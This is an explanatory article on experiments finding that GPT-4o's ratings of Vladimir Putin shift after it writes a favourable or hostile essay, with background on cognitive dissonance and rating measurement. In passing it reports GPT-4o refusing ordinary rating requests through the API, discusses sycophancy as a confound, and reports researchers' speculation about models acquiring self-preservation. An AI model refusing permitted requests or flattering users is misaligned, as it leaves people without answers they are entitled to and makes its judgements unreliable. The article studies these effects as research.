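# How writing a persuasive essay changes a language model's later rating of a political leader

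## The question and the human experiments behind it

A chat model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to answer people in conversation. It will write an essay for or against almost anything, and it will also give its own verdict if asked. Writing the essay can affect the verdict. Suppose a user asks for 600 words in praise of a national leader, then announces a separate task and asks the model to rate his leadership from 1 to 7. The essay gave the model no new information about the leader, because the model wrote it. Yet the rating tends to be higher than it would have been after an essay on a neutral subject. If the 600 words were hostile instead, the rating tends to be lower.

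Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o rated Vladimir Putin far more favourably after writing an essay praising him than after writing one attacking him. Steven Lehr said in the Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* that people do not usually change their opinion of a public figure that much after so short a text.

The finding that the ratings change is fairly secure, but the reason is less clear. Lehr and colleagues see the change as an analogue of the human tendency to bring opinions into line with actions, and they took their procedure from experiments on people that go back to the 1950s. Judging the comparison requires knowing how a chat model handles a conversation and what the human experiments found.

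### What the model has to go on

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting which token (a word or part of a word) is likely to come next and adding one to the text so far. The *context window* is all the text the model can draw on when it makes each prediction. *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for Claude developers, compares it to working memory and distinguishes it from the training data.

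According to OpenAI's guide for developers, each request to a model is "independent and stateless," meaning the model carries nothing over from its last reply. A conversation looks continuous to the user because the software sends the earlier messages, including the model's own replies, along with each new one. OpenAI's servers can resend them automatically, but the company still bills for the earlier text as input.

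So when the user asks about the leader, the model's input contains the request for an essay, the whole essay, and the new question. A person who gave a speech ten minutes ago remembers giving it, and perhaps remembers how reluctant he felt. GPT-4o has only the transcript. (Some newer models write out their reasoning before they reply. By default Anthropic keeps that reasoning in the window for its recent models and strips it out for older ones, so even a model that reasoned about its essay may later have only the essay.)

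Writing the essay does not alter the trained model, so it normally has no effect on the answer when a user asks the same question in a new chat. The exception is when the chat product has a memory feature. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats when the feature is on. Claude's memory is on by default for individual plans, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, but it does not store political topics unless the user opts in. Lehr and colleagues used the ordinary ChatGPT website with memory switched off, so their conversations could not affect one another through that feature.

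### Why "stated evaluation"

Lehr and colleagues write of GPT-4o's *attitudes* towards Putin. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025), a study of opinion change in language models, gives a standard psychological definition of an attitude as a summary evaluation of a person, object or issue that disposes its holder to respond favourably or unfavourably. An attitude in this sense draws together beliefs, emotions and behaviour. A rating at the end of a chat is poor evidence for most of that. It doesn't measure emotion, and the disposition, if there is one, may not outlast the conversation.

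The word *belief* fits language models better, at least on one reading. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's pragmatic view, on which a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) finds that early models often failed this test, but that highly capable ones behave coherently enough for us to predict what they do by attributing beliefs to them. However, *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* also warns that a change of context easily modifies a model's beliefs, and that models readily take the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. If a model writes 600 words in support of a leader and then rates that leader favourably, we therefore do not know whether its belief has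 changed or it is still playing the advocate.

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) writes *p*(*y* | *x*, ∅) for the probability that a model gives answer *y* to question *x* when nothing comes before the question, and *p*(*y* | *x*, *c*) for the probability once the conversation contains some earlier text *c*. A shift is a difference between those two distributions. Here *x* is the request for a rating, *y* is the rating, and *c* is the essay together with the request that produced it. Each answer is one draw from a range of possible answers, so we can learn little from a single rating, and experimenters have to run the same conversation many times. The paper calls *y* the model's "stated belief" and measures it separately from behaviour, meaning the actions that a model takes when it has tools to use.

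*Stated evaluation* means the rating or verdict that a model gives when asked, whether or not a lasting attitude lies behind it.

Human answers, including the ratings in the experiments described below, call for some of the same caution. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), a paper on the human judgements that companies use to train chat models, discusses what survey researchers call non-attitudes. When asked the same question months apart, many respondents gave answers that were close to random. They had no settled opinion but answered anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

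### One dollar and twenty dollars

In an *induced compliance* experiment, the experimenter gets someone to argue for a position, usually one the person does not hold, and then asks for the person's own view. The best-known early example is Festinger and Carlsmith's *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (1959), whose title uses the older name for the procedure.

Psychologists already knew by then that arguing a case can persuade the person arguing it. Irving Janis and Bert King had subjects improvise a speech for a view they disagreed with. The speakers' opinions moved towards the view they had argued, and moved further than those of people who only heard the speech or who read out a prepared text. Janis and King thought the improvisers had convinced themselves by thinking up new arguments.

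Reinforcement theory, influential at the time, implied that paying people more for the speech would change their attitudes more, as Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues note in their textbook treatment, *Cognitive Dissonance*. Herbert Kelman had tested this prediction in 1953 and found the reverse, but the larger reward in his study had also persuaded more people to comply, so he was comparing different sorts of people.

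Festinger and Carlsmith recruited 71 male students at Stanford for what they called an experiment on "measures of performance". Each student spent half an hour repeatedly filling and emptying a tray of twelve spools with one hand. He then spent another half hour turning 48 square pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter sat by with a stopwatch and took notes. The tasks' only purpose was to give every student the same boring, mildly unpleasant experience.

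The experimenter then told each student that the study compared people who knew nothing about the tasks beforehand with people whom an assistant had told that the tasks were fun. Feigning embarrassment, he told students in two of the three groups that the assistant could not come that day. He asked them to take the assistant's place and tell the next subject that the tasks were fun, and offered each student $1 in one group and $20 in the other. The "next subject" was a young woman who worked for the experimenters. She mentioned that a friend had found the experiment dull, and most students assured her that it was very interesting.

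Afterwards the student went to another office, where an interviewer asked him to rate how enjoyable the tasks had been on a scale from −5 to +5, supposedly for the psychology department's own review of its experiments. The interviewer did not know which group he belonged to. Students in the control group, who had told nobody anything, gave an average of −0.45. Those who had received twenty dollars gave −0.05, hardly different. Those who had received one dollar gave +1.35, and the difference between the two paid groups was statistically significant (*p* = .03). When asked whether they would take part in a similar experiment, the groups showed the same pattern, averaging −0.62, −0.25 and +1.20 in the same order, but individual answers varied too much for the result to be conclusive. The groups barely differed on how much they had learned from the experiment, a question unrelated to the lie.

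The smaller payment produced the larger change in opinion. If bigger rewards changed opinions more, the students paid twenty dollars would have been more enthusiastic.

The quality of what the students said apparently does not explain the difference between the groups. Janis and King's account would suggest that the students paid one dollar tried harder and so persuaded themselves. But Festinger and Carlsmith had secretly recorded the conversations, and two raters who did not know the payments scored them for content, persuasiveness and time spent on the subject. The students paid twenty dollars scored slightly higher on every measure.

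The experiment was small by today's standards, with 20 students per group after 11 were excluded. Seven of the 11 came from the one-dollar group, and two of those seven had told the young woman that the tasks were boring and that someone had hired them to say otherwise. Those two probably hadn't changed their minds much, so excluding them may have slightly strengthened the result.

Later researchers mostly asked people to write an essay instead of telling a lie, and varied whether they had a choice instead of how much they were paid. Buttlar and colleagues explain that everyone writes against their own opinion, but the experimenter tells half of them that they are free to refuse and simply instructs the rest. An instruction, like a twenty-dollar payment, gives people an outside reason for what they wrote. On the classic account, those who felt free to refuse should therefore change their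 opinions more, but a large replication in 2024 did not find that they did. Lehr and colleagues adapted this version of the experiment for GPT-4o.

### Dissonance and self-perception

Leon Festinger had set out his explanation, *cognitive dissonance*, in a 1957 book, two years before the paper on the experiment. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding two thoughts that do not fit together, such as "that was dull" and "I said it was fun". People try to get rid of this discomfort, and they can do so by changing one of the thoughts. The student cannot take back what he said, so he revises his opinion of the pegs.

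The payment matters because it helps justify the lie. Festinger and Carlsmith proposed that dissonance depends on *D* / (*D* + *C*), where *D* is the weight of the thoughts that clash with the act and *C* is the weight of those that justify it. To use invented numbers, if *D* is 1 and a payment of one dollar makes *C* 1, the ratio is one half. If twenty dollars makes *C* 9, the ratio falls to one tenth, and there is little discomfort left to remove. The opinion should therefore change most when the pressure is just enough to get the person to comply.

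In 1967, Daryl Bem offered a rival account, which he called *self-perception*. In his view, people often infer their own attitudes much as an observer would, from what they did and the circumstances. An observer who sees a man paid twenty dollars to praise a task attributes the praise to the money. If the man was paid one dollar, the observer supposes that he may have liked the task. Bem proposed that the man reasons about himself in the same way, so discomfort is not needed to explain his attitude. Attempts to decide between the theories by comparing the ratings they predicted had little success, because each theory could explain results cited as support for the other.

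Dissonance theory and self-perception theory make different assumptions about the subject. Dissonance requires a subject who already holds an opinion, knows they have acted against it, and is motivated to relieve the discomfort this causes. An essay that agrees with the writer's existing opinion causes no such discomfort. Self-perception requires a subject who has access to their own behavior, treats it as their own, and discounts it as evidence of their opinion when outside pressure explains it.

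Lehr and colleagues think GPT-4o has most likely picked up from human writing a pattern of behaviour that mimics the human one. They do not claim that it feels discomfort or examines itself as people do. Self-perception theory is easier to apply to a language model than dissonance theory, because a transcript records conduct but contains nothing that obviously corresponds to discomfort. A model could in principle treat a favourable essay as evidence about the speaker whose next line it has to supply. This simplified version of self-perception is very close to the idea that favourable text leads to more favourable text. To distinguish the two, an experiment would have to show that the effect depends on whose essay it was.

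### What else could move a model's rating

The simplest explanation is that the model is continuing the text in its context window. After a page of praise, it predicts more praise, because that is what usually follows. Lehr and colleagues call this a "context window effect" and accept that it may account for part of their result. If it accounted for the full result, the same essay should have the same effect whether the model wrote it, the user pasted it in, or it came from a newspaper.

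Authorship might add something to that. It involves both whether the model generated the essay and whom the conversation presents as its author. These are easy to separate in a model, because an experimenter can insert any text into the transcript as the model's earlier reply, but hard to separate in a person. Janis and King's improvisers changed their opinions more than people who read a prepared speech aloud. That is a reason to think composing a text matters, but the improvisers were people who remembered composing it.

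Lehr and colleagues found that GPT-4o's ratings shifted more when they told it that it could choose which essay to write. Their case that the model has something like a self rests mainly on this result, because praise in the context window should have the same effect whether or not the model chose to write it.

Finally, the model may be accommodating the person who asked. Someone who requests an essay in praise of Putin may well admire him, and a model that tends to give users what they seem to want (*sycophancy*) could rate him more favorably as a result. To guard against this, Lehr and colleagues told GPT-4o that the rating was an unrelated task and that it should give its "true perceptions". Festinger and Carlsmith had a stronger safeguard, because their participants gave ratings in a second office to an interviewer who knew nothing of the lie. A chat model can't be separated from the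 request in this way, because the request stays in the conversation with the essay. Starting a new conversation removes both, and pasting the essay back in changes who appears to have written it.

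## The Putin essay experiments with GPT-4o

GPT-4o had trained on a vast amount of text about Vladimir Putin, both for and against him. Lehr and colleagues reasoned that writing another 600 words should therefore do little to change its view of him. They tested this in October and November 2024 with two studies, one of 150 conversations and one of 900. The team included Mahzarin Banaji of Harvard, who has studied implicit bias for decades, and Eddie Harmon-Jones, who edited a book on dissonance theory. They designed the experiment much as psychologists would for people, with a cover story and a control group.

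### The conversation, step by step

The researchers began every conversation in Study 1 with the cover story that they were preparing materials for a future study. They asked GPT-4o for an essay of about 600 words arguing that Putin was either a good leader or a bad one, and told it that it could "freely choose" which to write. They then added that they already had a few anti-Putin essays and needed more pro-Putin ones, or the reverse, and this hint determined which essay GPT-4o wrote. In the control condition, they asked for an essay on the normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve used in statistics.

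The Putin essays were very one-sided. The researchers later had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 read all 600 essays from Study 2 and estimate, on a scale from 1 to 7, how good a leader each writer thought Putin was. The estimates averaged about 6.5 for the favourable essays and 1.1 for the unfavourable ones.

After GPT-4o wrote its essay, the researchers thanked it and asked it to rate some of Putin's qualities as an "unrelated task." To guard against sycophancy, they told it to base its answers on its broad knowledge of Putin and the world, not on the earlier task.

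The researchers added that instruction after ten pilot studies, and it seems to have weakened the effect without removing it. In the first pilot, GPT-4o rated Putin's overall leadership 2.4 to 3.0 points higher after a favourable essay than after an unfavourable one, compared with 1.5 points in Study 1. This comparison is rough because OpenAI updated GPT-4o in the meantime and the researchers reworded their opening request. In a cleaner comparison, between two small pilots with nearly identical procedures, the effect size was roughly half as large with the instruction as without it.

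GPT-4o then answered four questions on seven-point scales: how good a leader Putin is overall, how positive or negative he is for Russia, how effective his economic policies have been, and how visionary or short-sighted he is. For overall leadership, 1 meant "very bad", 4 "neither good nor bad" and 7 "very good". GPT-4o could give whole or fractional ratings.

A model that has just called Putin a bad leader might call him short-sighted simply to be consistent. To avoid this, the researchers asked for each of the four ratings in a separate branch of the conversation, so that each came after the same essay with no other rating before it. ChatGPT lets users edit an earlier message and rerun the conversation from that point. After recording GPT-4o's first answer, the researchers replaced the first question with the second, which removed the first question and its answer from the context window.

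### Keeping other influences out

The researchers switched off ChatGPT's memory after a pilot led them to suspect that saving a memory had somehow changed GPT-4o's later answer. In the pilot, GPT-4o saved a memory in every control conversation that nominally offered it a choice about its essay on the normal distribution, and in none that ordered it to write one. The researchers deleted the memories after each chat, but GPT-4o still rated Putin's leadership style differently in the two control groups, at 2.52 and 2.94.

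The researchers also noticed that GPT-4o's ratings varied between accounts and from day to day. One account might rate Putin lower than the others for several days, regardless of which essay GPT-4o had written first. They guessed that OpenAI was giving different users different versions of the model, or different hidden instructions. If they had collected most of the unfavourable essays on an account that was rating Putin low that week, the low ratings would have looked like an effect of the essays.

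They dealt with this by running the conditions in matched groups. In Study 1, each group had one favourable, one control and one unfavourable conversation, all on the same account and the same day. Study 2 had six conditions, so each group had six conversations. Any drift in the ratings should then have affected all conditions about equally.

The researchers typed their prompts into the ChatGPT website, although they had first considered automating the work through OpenAI's API, which lets programs send requests to a model. In a pilot with the API, GPT-4o often refused to rate Putin after writing about the normal distribution. In all 20 control conversations that ordered it to write that essay, it refused to rate either his overall leadership or his impact on Russia. It refused far less often after writing an essay about Putin. The researchers called the difference mysterious. Writing an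 essay about a politician may affect whether a model will rate him, as well as how high the rating is.

The API pilot also showed a large gap between ratings after favourable and unfavourable essays, so the effect was not limited to the website. But the control ratings may depend on the website, because GPT-4o would not give them through the API. Refusals were rare on the website, and when GPT-4o did refuse to write an essay, the researchers discarded the conversation and ran it again.

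Lehr and colleagues describe both studies as preregistered, meaning that they filed a dated plan before analysing the results. They collected the data for Study 1 between 14 and 20 October, before filing the plan, but report that they did not look at it until afterwards. They collected the data for Study 2 after filing, between 22 October and 1 November. They reran one group of six conversations in January 2025 after finding that someone had asked for ratings in a chat where GPT-4o had refused to write the essay. Collecting the Study 1 data before filing the plan matters little for the main finding, because all 12 pilots showed ratings shifting in the direction of the essay, and the shifts were too large for a flexible choice of analysis to explain.

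### How far the ratings moved

The *essay effect* is the difference between a model's ratings after a favourable essay and its ratings after an unfavourable or unrelated one. To measure it, the researchers combined the four ratings from each conversation into a single score. They standardised the scores so that a score of 0 was the average of all 150 conversations in Study 1, and a score of 1 was one standard deviation above that average.

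The mean score was 1.035 after a favourable essay, −0.002 after a control essay and −1.033 after an unfavourable one. Compared with the control group, Cohen's *d* (the difference between two means divided by their pooled standard deviation) was 2.16 for favourable essays and 1.80 for unfavourable ones. Effects in human experiments of this kind are much smaller, but *d* is larger when answers vary less, and GPT-4o's answers varied little.

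The shifts are easier to picture in points on the original scales. These are the averages from Study 1:

| Question (1 to 7) | After favourable essay | After control essay | After unfavourable essay | Favourable minus unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall leadership | 4.71 | 3.91 | 3.17 | 1.54 |
| Impact on Russia | 4.57 | 3.03 | 2.44 | 2.14 |
| Economic effectiveness | 5.23 | 4.67 | 4.07 | 1.17 |
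| Vision | 5.16 | 5.05 | 4.44 | 0.72 |

On average, GPT-4o rated Putin close to "slightly bad" as a leader after writing an essay against him and close to "slightly good" after writing one in his favor. The Harvard Gazette reports differences of 1.5 points for overall leadership and two points for impact on Russia, which agree with these averages.

The figures in the table come from the January 2025 preprint. Lehr and colleagues published the paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) that May. The published abstract describes the results in the same words as the preprint, and Dolan (2025) reports the same sample sizes in an article on the published paper for the news site PsyPost, *ChatGPT mimics human cognitive dissonance in psychological experiments, study finds*.

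The essays' effects differed across the four ratings. A favourable essay raised the rating of Putin's impact on Russia by a point and a half, while an unfavourable one lowered it by only 0.6. For vision, the unfavourable essay lowered the rating by 0.6 and the favourable one raised it by just 0.1, which was not statistically significant. Ratings may move further where the scale leaves more room, since GPT-4o already rated Putin as slightly bad for Russia and slightly visionary, but this doesn't explain the economic ratings in Study 2. Those started a little above the midpoint, yet rose by 0.8 after a favourable essay and fell by less than half a point after an unfavourable one.

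In Study 2, the researchers repeated the procedure with 150 conversations in each of six conditions. They used the same three kinds of essay, but offered GPT-4o a nominal choice in half the conversations and gave it a direct order in the other half. On the combined score, all four groups that had written about Putin differed clearly from their control groups in the direction their essays argued. On the individual questions, 14 of the 16 comparisons with a control group were statistically significant.

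Even so, GPT-4o's ratings were much milder than its essays. Claude estimated that the favourable essays in Study 2 implied a rating of about 6.5 for Putin's leadership, and the unfavourable ones about 1.1. GPT-4o's average ratings in that study all lay between 3.1 and 4.6, and the gap between its ratings after favourable and unfavourable essays was less than a third of the gap between the essays themselves. If GPT-4o had simply kept playing the advocate, it would presumably have given Putin a 6 or a 7 after praising him. The averages could mean that it was still playing the part to some degree, or that the essay shifted a judgement otherwise based on what the model had learned in training.

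### Other leaders and other models

According to the Harvard Gazette, replications with essays on the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and the Egyptian president, Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, confirmed the result. In the preprint, these are small pilots that Lehr and colleagues ran before the main studies. Two were about Xi, with 120 conversations each, and one was about el-Sisi, with 80.

In all three, GPT-4o rated the leader's overall performance 1.0 to 2.7 points higher after a favourable essay than after an unfavourable one. Most of the difference came from the unfavourable essays. In the first Xi pilot, for example, GPT-4o rated Xi about 5.2 after a control essay, 5.5 after a favourable one and 3.3 after an unfavourable one. GPT-4o's usual rating of Xi may already have been near the highest it would give a controversial leader.

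The pilots were also less careful than the main studies. The researchers did not tell GPT-4o to disregard the essay in any of them. In the second Xi pilot and the el-Sisi pilot, they also asked GPT-4o, after the essay, to agree that it had, or had not, freely chosen to write it. One version of this question called the essay "highly positive", which restated the essay's slant just before the rating. The pilots are good evidence that the essay effect is not confined to Putin, but little evidence of how large it would be for another leader under the stricter procedure.

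The best independent evidence comes from critics who reject the study's interpretation and so had no obvious interest in confirming the effect. In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) repeated Study 1 three times with the original prompts, varying whether the model or the user supplied the essay. The ratings shifted in the direction of the essay every time, both on the chat website and through the API. Their letter does not identify the model they used.

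No other group seems to have published a repetition of the experiment, whether with another leader, a non-political subject or a newer model. Lehr told Dolan in 2025 that he did not know how consistently the result would replicate or whether it was specific to GPT-4o. The data are now almost two years old, which makes replication more pressing. The name GPT-4o also covers more than one version. OpenAI released a new one during the pilots, and the researchers thought that the model's behaviour had changed. The essay effect still appeared after the update, which is mildly encouraging, but the two versions were presumably similar.

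### The claim about selfhood

Lehr and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o has developed the beginnings of a humanlike drive to be consistent, and that it has "some functional analog to the human sense of self". A functional analog does the same job as the original, whatever it is made of and whether or not it involves experience. Their claim is therefore that something in GPT-4o plays the part that a sense of self plays when people change their opinions to fit what they have done, which doesn't require GPT-4o to be aware of itself.

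The essay effect alone would not support these conclusions because, as Lehr and colleagues accept, it could be a context window effect. Their argument depends on Study 2, where the shifts were larger when GPT-4o nominally had a choice of which essay to write.

The leading explanations of why choice should matter in people all refer to a self. Elliot Aronson's version of dissonance theory holds that people are uncomfortable when an action conflicts with their idea of who they are. In Claude Steele's version, the action threatens their sense of their own integrity. Even in Bem's self-perception theory, people draw conclusions about themselves. Lehr and colleagues therefore argue that if choice also affects GPT-4o's ratings, there must be an agent of some kind in GPT-4o, at least "as a point of cognitive reference".

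That last step is doubtful. The theories explain why *people* respond to choice. A model trained on human writing might reproduce the response without having whatever produces it in people. Text in which someone volunteers an opinion probably differs from text in which someone is told to state it, and a model could learn that difference. Lehr and colleagues come close to granting this when they describe the effects as most likely "a kind of emergent mimicry of human characteristics". They also caution against automatically concluding that GPT is what it resembles. But if mimicry is enough to explain the result, the result does not imply that GPT-4o contains an agent.

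A model with a functional self should respond to more than the words "freely choose". It should, for instance, treat its own essay differently from someone else's. Lehr and colleagues did not test this, since GPT-4o wrote every essay in their studies. The large replication of 2024 also made it less certain that choice matters in people.

Although Lehr and colleagues use the word *selfhood*, they write that their results do not indicate consciousness or free will. Lehr told Dolan that the models "will not feel hurt if you insult them". He also said that the mechanism is unknown, and especially hard to study because OpenAI discloses so little about its models. In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) deny that they treated the model as human and repeat that the results do not indicate sentience.

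Some of the wording became stronger between the preprint and the published paper, though nothing in the reported results explains the change. The preprint's title refers to "cognitive consistency", a broad term that covers both dissonance and self-perception. The PNAS paper's title uses "cognitive dissonance", the name of one particular theory. The preprint describes the choice result as "suggesting" an analogue of selfhood. The telecoms company Orange's page *the drive to simulate human behaviour in ai agents* quotes a passage, apparently from the published version, that uses "We conclude" instead.

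Lehr and colleagues also see the result as a warning for AI safety. They argue that if a model can pick up one humanlike drive that its makers did not intend, it might pick up others, such as self-preservation or aggression. This worry does not depend on the study, which adds only a little support for it. GPT-4o wrote essays on request and answered questions about a politician. It had no opportunity to pursue a goal of its own, so a shift of a point or two in its ratings is weak evidence about what it would try to do if it had that opportunity.

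## What a model's numerical rating measures

The averages in the Putin study summarise 50 or 150 conversations per condition. Their meaning depends partly on how the researchers turned each reply into a number and partly on how much a model's ratings vary without an essay request.

### Two ways to obtain a rating

The obvious method is to run the same conversation many times and average the ratings. This is the only option on the ChatGPT website, which shows only the finished reply. The drawback is sampling error. In Study 1, fifty conversations were enough to estimate the average leadership rating after a favourable essay to within about 0.13 points, which is precise enough to detect a shift of 0.8. Smaller samples can miss uncommon answers. If a model gives an answer 5% of the time, there is a more than one in three chance that it won't appear in 20 conversations.

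The alternative is to read the probabilities directly. Before a model adds a token, it assigns a probability to every token it could add, and some companies' APIs report the logarithms of the highest ones. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, used these to study how eight models revise their answers to moral dilemmas on a scale from 1 to 7. They took the log-probability ℓ of each digit at the position where the answer goes, and converted the seven values into probabilities that add up to 1:

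*P*(*i*) = exp(ℓ*ᵢ*) / [exp(ℓ₁) + exp(ℓ₂) + … + exp(ℓ₇)]

The expected rating is then each digit times its probability, added up:

*E* = 1 × *P*(1) + 2 × *P*(2) + … + 7 × *P*(7)

Suppose a model gives a rating of 3 a probability of 0.15, 4 a probability of 0.80 and 5 a probability of 0.05. Its expected rating is 3.9. If the probabilities after it writes an essay are 0.05, 0.60 and 0.35, the expected rating is 4.3. The most likely answer is 4 both times, so someone who asked once before the essay and once after would probably see no change.

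Not every company reports what this method needs. For GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3.7-Max, Wang and Koch could get only the five likeliest tokens, so they treated any missing digit as having no probability, after checking that this lost less than 1% of the total for the digits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports no log-probabilities at all. For that model they went back to asking repeatedly, 20 times per question at a *temperature* of 1.0. (Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token. At zero, the model always takes the likeliest one.)

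When a model has to choose between two labelled options, their order can also affect its answer. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026), a study of how models favour some countries over others, measures the probabilities of the answers A and B with the two countries in both orders, then averages the results. Otherwise a model that tends to pick A would appear to favour whichever country came first.

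Reading digit probabilities would have worked poorly in the Putin study. GPT-4o could give fractional ratings, and the probability of the first digit doesn't distinguish 3 from 3.5. It also explained its ratings in words, and if the explanation comes before the number, the probabilities depend on which explanation it happened to write. The study would still have needed many conversations, because each one contained a different essay.

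### When the words and the number disagree

Unexpectedly, GPT-4o sometimes described Putin in its explanation as a "slightly to somewhat bad" leader and then gave him 3.5. On the scale it had been given, "somewhat bad" was 2 and "slightly bad" was 3, so the description implied 2.5. A rating of 3.5 falls between "slightly bad" and "neither good nor bad". Lehr and colleagues compare this to people misreading a scale.

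The preregistered plan did not cover answers whose number and words disagreed, so the researchers decided how to handle them after seeing the answers. Two coders recorded every answer twice, once from the number and once from the words. In the second version, they let the words override the number only when GPT-4o had used the scale's exact labels and those labels clearly contradicted the number. If it wrote that Putin "leans" towards being somewhat bad and gave him a 3, the coders recorded 3 both times, because leaning towards a label might mean falling short of it. The main analysis averages the two versions, so an answer of 3.5 in numbers and 2.5 in words counts as 3, although GPT-4o did not give that rating in either form.

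Lehr and colleagues suspect that the words are more reliable, since language models handle text better than numbers. That is plausible, but the choice of scoring hardly changes the essay effect. In Study 1, the effect of a favourable essay was *d* = 2.11 with the words alone and 2.21 with the numbers alone. The scoring mattered more for a smaller difference in Study 2, between unfavourable essays that GPT-4o nominally chose to write and those it was ordered to write. That difference was statistically significant in the words (*p* = .015) but not in the numbers (*p* = .069).

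The researchers also had to justify merging four questions into one score. They report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.84 for Study 1. This statistic measures how closely a set of answers rise and fall together, and 0.84 is respectable for a questionnaire. But they calculated it across all 150 conversations, and the essays pushed all four ratings the same way. Some of the agreement between the questions therefore comes from the essays, and it is less clear that the four would measure a single opinion of Putin if there had been no essays.

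### Why *d* is so large

The combined scores have a standard deviation of 1 across all of Study 1, but much of that comes from the differences between the three kinds of essay. Among conversations with the same kind of essay, the scores are closer together. The standard deviation was 0.447 after favourable essays and 0.509 after control essays. With equal groups, the pooled figure is the square root of the average of their squares, which is 0.479. The means were 1.035 and −0.002, so

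*d* = (1.035 + 0.002) / 0.479 = 2.16

The unfavourable essays moved the score by nearly the same amount, 1.031. Their *d* is only 1.80 because the ratings after them varied more, which made the divisor larger (0.574).

In a study of people, a *d* of 2.16 would mean that the average person who had written the favourable essay gave a higher rating than about 98% of those who had not. That would be an enormous effect, because it would be large compared with how much people disagree about politicians. The divisor in the Putin study measures how much GPT-4o's answers varied when the researchers repeated the same conversation, including any variation from differences between the essays and between versions of the model, rather than how much people disagree.

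In Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment, students paid one dollar rated the dull tasks 1.4 points higher than those paid twenty, on a scale from −5 to +5. This difference was 14% of the scale's length, and its *p*-value of .03, with 20 students per group, corresponds to a *d* of about 0.7. In Study 1, writing a favourable essay raised GPT-4o's rating of Putin's overall leadership by 0.8 points, or 13% of the scale's length, with a *d* of 1.83. The two shifts are about the same size relative to their scales, but the *d* is more than twice as large for GPT-4o because the students' ratings varied much more than GPT-4o's.

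The standard deviation used to calculate *d* also varies between models for reasons unrelated to essays. On Wang and Koch's moral dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its most common answer about 98% of the time, while DeepSeek-V3.2 gave its most likely answer a probability of about 0.69. If the other answers were all one step away on the scale, the standard deviations would be 0.14 for Claude and 0.46 for DeepSeek. An essay that moved both models by half a point would then produce a *d* of 3.6 for Claude and 1.1 for DeepSeek. A researcher can also shrink the standard deviation by setting the temperature to zero, which makes repeated conversations nearly identical. This can make *d* arbitrarily large without moving the average any further.

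Lehr and colleagues correctly call their effect sizes "enormous" by the standards of research on people, but a large effect size doesn't necessarily mean the ratings changed a lot. Points on the original scale are a better guide to how much they changed.

Study 1 is closer to asking one person the same question 150 times, and wiping their memory after each answer, than to asking 150 people. (If OpenAI was serving different versions to different accounts, it may have been a few near-identical people.) Running 900 conversations instead of 150 gives a more precise estimate of what GPT-4o did with these prompts in those weeks, but it doesn't make the result more likely to hold for another model or another way of asking. To learn about language models in general, researchers would need to sample models, leaders and wordings too, and treat each as a source of variation.

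### Ratings when there is no essay

Lehr and colleagues expected GPT-4o to be "highly stable in the views it expresses as its own". Later studies, most of which involve no essay, give reason to doubt that it is.

The most direct evidence is about language. Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, had eight models rate the leaders of 197 states. They adapted 39 questions from opinion surveys, such as whether the model approved of the leader's handling of the economy, and asked them in English and in Mandarin. The answers ran from 1 to 4, and the researchers rescaled them to run from −1 (unfavourable) to +1 (favourable). These are the averages for authoritarian leaders, with the change converted to points on a seven-point scale so that it can be compared with the Putin study:

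| Model | In English | In Mandarin | Change, in points on a 1–7 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.03 | 0.00 | 0.1 |
| Grok 3 Beta | −0.05 | −0.01 | 0.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.08 | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.09 | 0.09 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.15 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.21 | 0.28 | 1.5 |

All eight models rated leaders more favourably in Mandarin than in English. Switching languages changed the ratings of Ministral-8B, a small model, by about as much as writing a favourable rather than an unfavourable essay changed GPT-4o's rating of Putin's leadership. GPT-4o's own ratings barely changed between languages. These are averages over dozens of leaders, and the rating of any one leader could change much more or much less. In English, every model rated democratic leaders higher than authoritarian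 ones on average, but this gap was smaller in Mandarin for six of the eight.

*Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how far models' answers lean towards Russia in different languages. Across 35 countries, the answers leaned further towards Russia in the languages of countries where more people view Russia favourably (*r* = 0.57). A model's rating may therefore partly reflect common views among people who write in the language of the question.

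The language of the questions can even change which of two models looks more favourable. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave five models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, a questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social axis. Switching from English to Spanish or French reversed four or five of the ten comparisons between pairs of models. Independent translations gave broadly the same pattern, so the official translations don't fully explain it.

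Models also use scales differently. *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* (2025) compared models' scores with those from V-Dem, a project in which experts score how democratic countries are. GPT-4o scored about 80% of countries lower than the experts did, while Llama-3.1 scored 97% of them higher. Two models could therefore rank a set of leaders in the same order and still give them very different numbers.

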